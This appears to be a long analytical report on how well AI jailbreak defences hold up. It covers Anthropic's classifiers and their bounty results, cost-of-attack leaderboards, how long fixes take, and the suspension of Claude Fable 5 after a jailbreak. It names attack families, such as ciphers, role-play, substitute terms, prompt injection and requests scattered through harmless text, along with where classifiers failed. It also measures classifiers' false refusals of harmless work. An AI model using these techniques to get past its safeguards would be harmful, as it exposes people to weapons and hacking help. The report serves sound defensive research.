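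The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as Claude writes it, and after each token it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Training this classifier is awkward because each example has one label for the whole answer, and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. Sharma and colleagues trained it on a score that changes as training goes on:

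score(*t*) = (1 − ω) × *p*(*t*) + ω × max(*p*(1), …, *p*(*t*))

Here *p*(*t*) is the classifier's estimate at token *t*. During training, ω rises from 0, where the classifier learns from every token, to 1, where only the highest estimate so far counts. This matches how the system works in use, where a later, lower estimate can't restore an answer already cut off.

A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless questions. Anthropic's prototype was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. The next version had smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted subjects, and rules that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more computation and raised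 refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, though that rise could be chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Rules that cover more topics seem to cause more false refusals. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's rules, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### Two contests

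Anthropic had paid outsiders to attack the prototype for two months. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, though the estimate could be off by a third or more. They could win up to $15,000 for finding one method that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. None of the 113 reports described a method that got all ten answers, but nine described one that got more than six.

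One report's apparent success came from a programming error that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, so a good classifier can still fail because of the software around it. Many of the other high-scoring reports scored well mainly because of weaknesses in the grading. Attackers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got an answer so long that it happened to contain much of what the grader checked for.

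The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for a universal jailbreak, because an attack that worked on some of the questions would also show a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose this goal because a beginner making a weapon needs reliable help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Willison's objection is stronger if the attacker already knows most of the steps, or can get the missing ones from another company's model.

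In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to jailbreak the chemical-weapons version and get it to answer eight questions. It held for the first five of the seven days. Over the last two, four entrants got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a nearly universal one. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge, and Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

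The winning methods included ciphers, role-play, harmless substitutes for forbidden words, and prompt injection. All of these were known by 2023, so the simple prediction that new attacks would be variants of old ones would have been correct here too.

The contest also shows that the 4.4% figure is a poor guide to how a determined attacker would do, because it is the share of prepared prompts that got through, and a person can keep improving a prompt that nearly works. Anthropic points out that this was easier in the contest than it would be in real life, because an automatic grader told entrants when they had succeeded and the company left the classifiers unchanged all week.

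### A cheaper successor

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a request through harmless text, which the input classifier might miss. They could also get the model to answer in substitute terms, which the output classifier couldn't interpret without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions without an attack, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. These relative drops, called jailbreak taxes, were 34% and 56%. The difference between the two worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduced the model's capability even less.

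They replaced the input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. This took 50% more compute, so they added a lightweight detector that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. Frequent false alarms from the detector are acceptable because an alarm leads to a second check, not a refusal.

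The cheapest detector they tried was a probe, which uses calculations that the main model has already made:

P(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

The vector *a* is the model's internal activity at the current token, *w* and *b* are learned in training, and σ again gives a probability. On a 27-billion-parameter open model, this calculation would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

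The probe had the same training problem as the 2025 output classifier, because each whole exchange had only one label. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's score *z* (the number inside σ) over 16 tokens so that a single odd word wouldn't trigger it. They also weighted each position in the training loss in proportion to exp(*z*), so a position that scores 3 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3. Rating the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

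In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the decision depends on a weighted average of their scores. The pair did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. In the table, a serious break is an attack that got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight questions.

| System | Computing cost | Red-teaming queries | Serious breaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
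|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The new design clearly adds much less computation. If the older design added about a quarter to the computation needed to run the model, as in 2025, the new one adds less than 1%. The gain in security is less certain because the counts are so small. At the old rate, 198,000 queries would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the prizes.

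No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. Experts outside the programme found some for the version without the probe, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute showed that an automated attack could beat leading classifiers.

### Measuring security in hours

If every safeguard can be beaten, it is more useful to measure how much work that takes. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* states that by December 2025 the Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but that one model had taken about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier. Both tests were about biological misuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the Institute's work, Davies (2025) gave the times as about 10 minutes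 for the earlier model and just over seven hours for the later one.

The 40-fold figure depends heavily on the 10 minutes the testers took to break the earlier model, which they did with a public attack they already knew. If the developer had blocked that attack and the testers had then needed an hour, the ratio would have been about seven.

Two models tested in one subject also can't establish a trend. The Institute describes them only as two leading systems, so the difference may have more to do with which company made each model than with when it came out. If effort grew 40-fold every six months, the next model would take 280 hours to break and the one after that 11,200, or more than five years of full-time work, and nobody has reported anything like that. To find a trend, researchers would have to test a series of models from each company, in several subjects, with equally skilled attackers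 each time. Keeping the attackers' skill constant is hard, since Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defences improved.

Davies reported gaps nearly as large at a single point in time, both between models and between subjects. One model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. The latest models from different companies took from 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributed the improvements to targeted investment, because smarter models were only slightly harder to break. In a competition that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, models' scores on a science test accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness.

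Counting only the hours of people who succeed can also be misleading. In the test of Anthropic's final system, the one serious break took its finder 30 hours, but the whole group spent 1,736. An attacker who can hire a proven expert would need closer to 30 hours, while a newcomer would need closer to 1,736. If the finder shares the result, other attackers don't have to repeat the work.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

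In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI expressed the cost of an attack in dollars. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and rewrote them because companies tend to block the exact prompts that circulate. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500.

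In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested these combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. A combination first had to work on at least half of eight requests in a domain, and then on at least half of 24 others. They tested the combinations that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them. A jailbreak could therefore count as universal for cyberattacks even if it failed in chemistry.

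| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,200 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks in at least one domain, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random attacks, but more efficiently. The expert's attacks tended to do well where the random ones did, with a rank correlation of 0.93.

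The costs for Grok and Gemini are averages, while $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on the average cost. If *N* random combinations all fail, we can be 95% confident that an attacker would need at least about *N*/3 attempts on average, though a lucky one could succeed sooner. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have the same bound, so it can't show which is safer.

Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate for each domain. It treats near-copies of a jailbreak as fewer separate discoveries and includes the cost of checking that an attack is reliable. Leaving out the correction for near-copies, the estimate is roughly

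cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

The attacker tries each combination on eight requests, and gives those that pass another 95. Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, one combination in ten passes the first check and one in 50 is universal. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per combination on average, and finds a universal jailbreak for 0.05 × 17.5 × 50, or about $44. These are the actual estimates:

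| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | above $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | above $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

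The models' ranking stayed the same under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, but the ranking of domains is much less reliable. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. Under the careful estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains that broke. This could happen if many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on one idea.

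The team found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, but this result depends on the automatic judge, which missed 24% of the jailbreaks identified by human labels overall and 33% of those in biology. If it missed a third of the answers from every attack, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score 67% and not count as universal. By the same arithmetic, an explosives jailbreak that worked every time would score 73%, yet the team did find universal jailbreaks for explosives, so the misses can't have been spread evenly across attacks. Even so, the biology results for Grok and Gemini are less certain than they look. The results for Claude and GPT are more solid, because people checked 200 answers from two earlier models in those families and found no real jailbreaks.

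The test had other limits. Timm and colleagues used only prepared prompts and left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they expect to work better on the strongest models. They didn't check whether the dangerous answers were correct. The prices apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. A model that does well on the test can still be jailbroken, and a jailbreak did lead to Fable 5's suspension.

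FAR.AI built its Minimal Standard for Safeguards around the same jailbreaks. To meet it, a model must reliably refuse to help with weapons or cyberattacks when someone uses any known or easily found version of these jailbreaks. The standard is deliberately low, because other companies already stop them with publicly described defences. Timm and colleagues recommend screening inputs and outputs separately, monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity, and testing techniques in combination. They estimate that the best safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and repair, so a company that starts now may need a while to catch up, even though the methods are public.

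A ranking from August by the security company F5 (2026) also put Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

### The models of late 2026

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt will get a newer OpenAI or Google model to help with chemical or biological weapons.

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
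| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These percentages show that OpenAI's models still fail sometimes in the subjects that developers guard most closely. They can't be converted into FAR.AI's prices, because one successful attempt is not a universal jailbreak. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in biology after 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon. Real attempts are probably not independent, so the hardest requests would take many more. The gap between companies also seems smaller here than on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but the leaderboard compared different models and counted only attacks that worked on most requests.

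Classifiers can hide a weakness in the model behind them. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the biosecurity group tested Astra with its biology classifiers on and off. With them on, the system refused every request in a test about evading biosecurity screening. With them off, an early version of the model rarely refused, although previous models had. Testing only the finished product would not have shown that the refusals depended almost entirely on the classifiers. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a new version before release that refused every request with the classifiers off.

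### Why some subjects get so much more protection

Timm and colleagues write that developers have put the most effort into safeguards for biological weapons and hacking. The harm could be enormous, and Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason, because its own policy lets it release a model capable of helping people make such weapons only if its safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level. There is no similar barrier for most kinds of fraud or harassment, so a developer can release a model that is easy to jailbreak on those subjects.

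A developer's effort to block jailbreaks can be very narrow. An expert-guided search found ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, it found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. If the developer had made Grok more cautious in general, the search should have found fewer jailbreaks in those domains too.

Few people have an honest reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a classifier can block such questions without bothering many users. A classifier for fraud would have to tell a scammer's email from an ordinary sales letter. Hacking is in between, because the harm can be severe but penetration testers make many of the same requests as criminals.

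This protection also blocks some harmless work by biologists. An average over all traffic, such as Anthropic's 0.05%, is a poor measure of the effect on them because most users never ask about biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while continuing to bar work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic apparently considered so large a cut acceptable, which suggests that most of the blocks had been stopping harmless work.

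Some newer measurements also include how often a model answers harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines this with the share of harmful requests the model refuses, giving more weight to the refusals. Including harmless requests prevents a model that refuses everything from ranking first. The index begins with harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement. This makes the scores easier to defend, but companies get little credit for protecting users in the areas where safeguards are weakest.

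*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that there is still no agreed way to compare biological safeguards across companies. For individual jailbreaks, the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a common scale modelled on the one security workers use for software flaws. The scale would grade a jailbreak by how much ability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A dollar price covers only part of this, since a cheap jailbreak may give useless answers.

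These measurements can also go out of date quickly, because companies adjust their classifiers after release. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to 542 biology prompts, some dangerous and some harmless. Between early October and early November 2026, most models barely changed, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

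## How long fixes take, and the model suspended over a jailbreak

A jailbreak can do a lot of harm if it keeps working for a year, however little effort it took to find. One that took weeks to find may do little harm if the developer blocks it the next day. The fix delay is the time from an attack's first appearance to the deployment of a defence that stops it. For most attack families, at least one of these two dates is missing.

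### The dates that exist

In the table, a research defence is one tested in a paper, and a deployed defence is one that protects a product people use. There may have been a fix even where the table lists "unknown", since companies can change their models without announcing it.

| Attack | First use or publication | First known research defence | Deployed defence | Defence beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
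| Personas such as DAN | December 2022 | 2023 | 6 November 2023, partial | Yes, date unknown |
| Planted instructions (prompt injection) | February 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | By August 2026 |
| Base64 | July 2023 | Unknown | Probably by October 2023 | Unknown |
| Optimised strings | July 2023 | August 2023 | Unknown | October 2023 (research filter) |
| Low-resource languages | October 2023 | October 2023 | Unknown | Unknown |
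| Harmful fine-tuning through a paid service | October 2023 | October 2023 | Before October 2023, partial | October 2023 |
| Many-shot prompts | April 2024 | April 2024 | By April 2024, partial | December 2024, in a combined attack |
| Gradual conversations | April 2024 | June 2024 | Unknown | August 2024 (research defence) |
| Repeated attempts (Best-of-N) | December 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
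| Attacks on Anthropic's first classifiers | February 2025 | January 2026 | Unknown | February 2026 |
| The technique used on Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Unknown | 1 July 2026 | Unknown |

Four of the 11 attacks had a research defence within about a month, and in three of those cases the same paper described both the attack and the defence. But the defences often failed quickly. The perplexity filter for optimised strings had been out for less than two months when PAIR produced readable prompts that such a filter could seldom catch. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) points out that people publicly broke many defences, including the method behind circuit breakers, within hours of their release.

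Only two rows have an exact date for a deployed fix. The delay was about 11 months for personas and about three weeks for the Fable technique, so the average of six months is far from both. Nobody has fixed planted instructions, which were still getting through in August 2026, 42 months after February 2023. Including them raises the average to about 18 months as of that date, and it will keep rising until they are fixed.

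Statisticians call an unfinished case like this censored, because we know only that the delay is longer than the time so far. Leaving such cases out makes defenders look faster than they are. A median could include them by counting each unfixed attack's delay as longer than the rest, but we can't calculate one here because six of the 11 deployed fixes have no date.

The delay also depends on who found the attack. Anthropic discovered many-shot jailbreaking itself and added some defences before publishing, so the delay counted from publication is zero or less, even though other people may have been using the method earlier. The delay depends on what counts as a fix, too. An average persona prompt still worked on OpenAI's November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in 10% of attempts, so a stricter standard would put the fix later.

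### Training a filter from one example

Because defences break so quickly, Peng and colleagues proposed that companies focus on fixing them fast. They tested this with six attacks, including PAIR, many-shot prompts, ciphers and conversations that gradually lead a model towards a forbidden subject. They protected three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with a filter that screens each prompt before the model receives it.

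The repair began with one successful example of each attack. Another model wrote 1,000 variants of each example, in the same style but asking for different harmful things, a step the researchers call proliferation. They then trained the filter on the variants and ordinary prompts.

The attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new uses of the same attacks and by 93.6% on altered versions that the filter hadn't seen, such as a cipher attack that switched to a different code. If 500 of every 1,000 attempts had succeeded before the repair, about two would succeed afterwards in the original form and 32 in the altered form.

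When Peng and colleagues trained the filter on the original examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests. Training it on 1,000 variants per attack reduced that to about 1.3%. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest to write the variants lowered the success rate by about 40%. The researchers also had a model write text patterns for blocking the attacks, which takes fewer resources than training a filter. The patterns worked well on the original attacks but much less well on altered versions.

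The researchers set the trained filter's threshold to refuse ordinary prompts about as often as before, so it did not succeed by refusing everything. They acknowledge that the filter had an advantage on ordinary prompts, because its training included some from the same collection they used to test it.

The experiment leaves out two difficulties. The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker could study the repaired filter and look for a way past it. The defender also started with an example of a working jailbreak, whereas a company first has to notice that somebody has used one.

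A company may take longer to notice a jailbreak than to fix it. In a hypothetical case, a jailbreak produces 100 harmful answers a day, the company takes ten days to notice it and one day to retrain the filter, and the new filter stops 93.6% of attempts. The model gives about 1,100 harmful answers before the fix and 190 in the 30 days after it. Halving the retraining time would prevent about 50 of them, while halving the time to notice would prevent about 500.

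Peng and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring and bug bounties. They also say rapid response suits misuse where each failure does limited damage or the attacker needs a long series of answers. If one answer could cause a disaster, repairing the filter afterwards is too late.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how well a jailbreak detector works over time without updates. They trained a small language model to recognise jailbreaks using about one month of data from 2023, then tested it on the following nine months. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% in the last month.

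They then retrained it every week. In one version, people labelled all the new prompts, and in the other, the previous week's detector did. The table gives the share of jailbreaks that each detector missed when it wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 1,000.

| Updates after the first month | Missed, whole test period | Missed, last month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Weekly, labelled by people | 0.3% | – |
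| Weekly, labelled by the detector | 0.3% | 0.3% |

A detector can usefully label its own training data if it still recognises most new jailbreaks. It labels a slightly unfamiliar prompt correctly, the next version learns from that prompt, and that version can then recognise slightly stranger ones. The method needs a good start, so retraining helped little when the detector began with only one week of human labels. Retrained monthly, it caught 95.6% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.5% for one that was never retrained, and its false alarm rate was slightly higher.

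The results probably make the problem look easier than it is, because Piet and colleagues simulated 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks instead of taking them from real traffic. The harmless prompts were real messages to a public chatbot. For the simulated jailbreaks, they used archived vote counts from Jailbreak Chat to draw ten prompts for each day. Half the time they favoured prompts with the most votes, as a beginner might, and half the time they favoured those gaining votes fastest, as an enthusiast might.

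These 3,000 cases came from only 76 prompts, each combined with many harmful requests, so an average prompt appeared about 40 times. A detector that retrains every week has many chances to learn a prompt that is repeated so often. The researchers also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, but an attacker who did would change a prompt as soon as it stopped working.

The other 900 or so jailbreaks came mainly from the collection that Shen and colleagues had made for their "Do Anything Now" study. Piet and colleagues first removed more than 1,000 prompts from that collection. People had called these prompts jailbreaks, but they weren't universal, because they were single-purpose role-play stories that couldn't be reused for other harmful requests.

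The detector did badly on a family of attacks it had not been trained on, catching only 12% of prompts with GCG's optimised strings and 9% of those from AutoDAN, a method that searches for more readable text. To find such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second system that ignores what a prompt looks like. When an answer seems harmful, the system replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others and checks whether the model answers those too. This system caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts.

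This second system raised false alarms on about 1% of harmless prompts, ten times the rate in the table. It also can't start until it has a harmful answer to work from. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could add a new kind of attack to the first detector's training data. A company can probably keep up with small changes in familiar jailbreaks automatically, but the first examples of a new family are likely to get through.

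### Fable 5 is switched off

The best-documented fix followed a jailbreak that may not have been dangerous. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 alongside Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small number of trusted partners could use Mythos, for defensive security work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

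The White House heard about the jailbreak within days. Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The officials decided to restrict access, and President Trump approved the decision soon after. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. A second security researcher had claimed to have jailbroken Fable.

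The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026) was running a script that kept testing his connection to Fable, and the connection stopped working at 9:59 pm.

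### What Amazon had found

Anthropic answered the same day with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, which says the letter from the government gave no details of the government's concern. The company believed the technique consisted essentially of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that the technique was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

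The company later supported the comparison with tests. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code for exploiting the single flaw. Anthropic had not mentioned this code in its first statement.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, also reviewed Amazon's findings, which Anthropic had shared with her. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she says the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day, and the government's response seemed out of proportion. She argued in her own post that security improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts called for the order to be withdrawn.

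Accounts of the technique differ. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that it was essentially a three-word request to fix some code. But Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that Amazon's team had used a series of prompts, and that the results could help someone produce exploit code in several stages. The short request may have been one part of a longer process.

People also disagreed about whether this was a jailbreak. According to Techzine, Moussouris said it was not. Anthropic says it deliberately sets Fable's classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. It calls these extra refusals a safety margin and says the technique got past one of them. The technique was a jailbreak because it got help that Fable was meant to refuse, even if that help was harmless.

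Anthropic compared Fable's answers with what other models could produce, while the officials were worried that researchers had got past the safeguards within days. The comparison doesn't fully address that worry, because even though weaker models could find these particular flaws, the same technique might have got much more out of Fable on harder code. A better test would be to try the technique on flaws that weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its account doesn't describe a test like this.

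### The repair

Anthropic trained a new classifier with the government's help, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

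The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of it. In Peng's experiment, a filter that blocked nearly all of the original attacks was less effective against altered ones.

The fix may also make little difference to anyone looking for the vulnerabilities that Amazon found. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, which the company says can find the same flaws and write the same exploit code. This makes sense as a way to keep people from using Fable's greater abilities, but much less sense if the flaws themselves are dangerous.

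The fix delay was between 19 and 22 days, depending on when Amazon first used the technique. But Fable had been available for less than four days when Anthropic switched it off, so for most of the delay neither attackers nor customers could use it. The persona jailbreaks of 2023 took longer to fix, and ChatGPT stayed online throughout. Switching off a model stops a jailbreak very quickly, but it also stops all the legitimate work people do with the model.

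The case also changed how companies release their models. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, reportedly because of similar concerns about hacking. Both companies asked for a more predictable process.

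### Grading a jailbreak from 0 to 4

Part of the trouble was the lack of an agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels are CJS-0 (none), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four criteria, and the total sets the level.

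| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | The answers match an expert's work or greatly speed it up |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is already public |

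If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level, for example if the developer can't fix the problem quickly, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic's worked example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that got a model to find it that month would have been serious, assuming no other tool could. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing.

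By the same rule, the Amazon technique would probably be rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. The assessor would stop before considering how easily the technique worked or how many people knew about it. This rule is reasonable for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. But applying the scale would also have settled the June dispute largely in Anthropic's favour, because an easy bypass doesn't count as a warning that a more harmful one may follow.

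Under the scale, a jailbreak's severity also depends on what other companies release, because the capability gained by jailbreaking one model can fall when a more capable model becomes widely available. A jailbreak of Fable could drop from CJS-3 to CJS-0 because someone released an open-weight model with the same hacking ability. The total danger would not have fallen, but fixing Fable would do less to reduce it.

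### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

An attacker gains little capability from a jailbreak that makes the model's answers much worse. Nikolić and colleagues found that this loss, which they call the jailbreak tax, had little to do with how often an attack succeeded. PAIR, in which one model rewrites prompts to attack another, caused the largest losses on school maths problems. Many-shot prompts caused very little loss, although they often failed to get an answer.

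They also tested Anthropic's safety training of Claude 3.5 Haiku by rewording maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking. The model refused 93% of them. To check whether a strange subject alone would confuse the model, they wrote another version about things such as unicorns and magic potions. PAIR and a similar method got the model to answer more than 99% of the harmful-sounding problems, but its accuracy was up to 26% lower than on the unicorn version.

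The tax covers only the questions that the model answers, so an attacker also has to allow for refusals:

share of normal score = success rate × (1 − jailbreak tax)

An attack that works 99% of the time but lowers the model's score by 26% when it works leaves the attacker with 73% of the model's normal score. If an attack doesn't lower the score but works only 20% of the time, the attacker gets 20%, unless they can try again.

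If larger models lost less accuracy when jailbroken, the jailbreak tax would protect less as AI improved. Nikolić and colleagues saw no such trend across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues found a clear trend in newer Claude models, where the average loss fell from 20.4 percentage points for Haiku 4.5 to 7.1 for Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort.

This is partly because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks in the later study used ciphers. A weak model makes mistakes decoding the question and then answers the wrong one. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and success at decoding correlated closely with correct answers. The study didn't include attacks in which another model rewrites the prompt, which had caused the worst losses in the earlier study. So a more capable model may be better at handling difficult ciphers but no better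 at handling badly rewritten questions.

Zhu and colleagues may also have slightly understated the loss. For each jailbreak and test, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result. They could pick the best because they knew the right answers, which a real attacker usually wouldn't.

The loss was larger on tests that needed more reasoning. Across all the models, it averaged 12.0% of normal accuracy on a test of mostly biology facts and 21.8% on a set of hard science questions. In a preliminary experiment, some of the jailbreaks lowered the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 on an agentic task by an average of 40%. A jailbroken model may therefore be less useful to a criminal on a long project than the multiple-choice results suggest.

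Developers still can't count on this loss for protection. The strongest automated attack on Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2% at maximum thinking effort. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release.

### Jailbreaks kept secret

Fix times can be measured only for attacks that somebody reveals. In July 2026, Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher known for publishing jailbreaks, said that a universal jailbreak was being withheld. Outsiders can't check such a claim without seeing the method or hearing from the developer. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but it could only report the ones it knew about.

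Keeping a jailbreak from the public can be responsible if the finder shows it to the developer, who can then train a filter on it before criminals learn the method. If the finder tells nobody, the developer has no example to train on, and someone else may discover the same weakness and use it. On the severity scale, secrecy lowers a jailbreak's score only when a trusted person is keeping the secret.

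Anthropic has tried to make private reporting easier. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws, where researchers can report possible hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also said it was setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. To investigate jailbreaks nobody has reported, it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days. A researcher whose method works on several companies' models still has to report it to each one separately, and any company that doesn't hear about it will start fixing it late.

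## Tests of whether new attacks can be predicted

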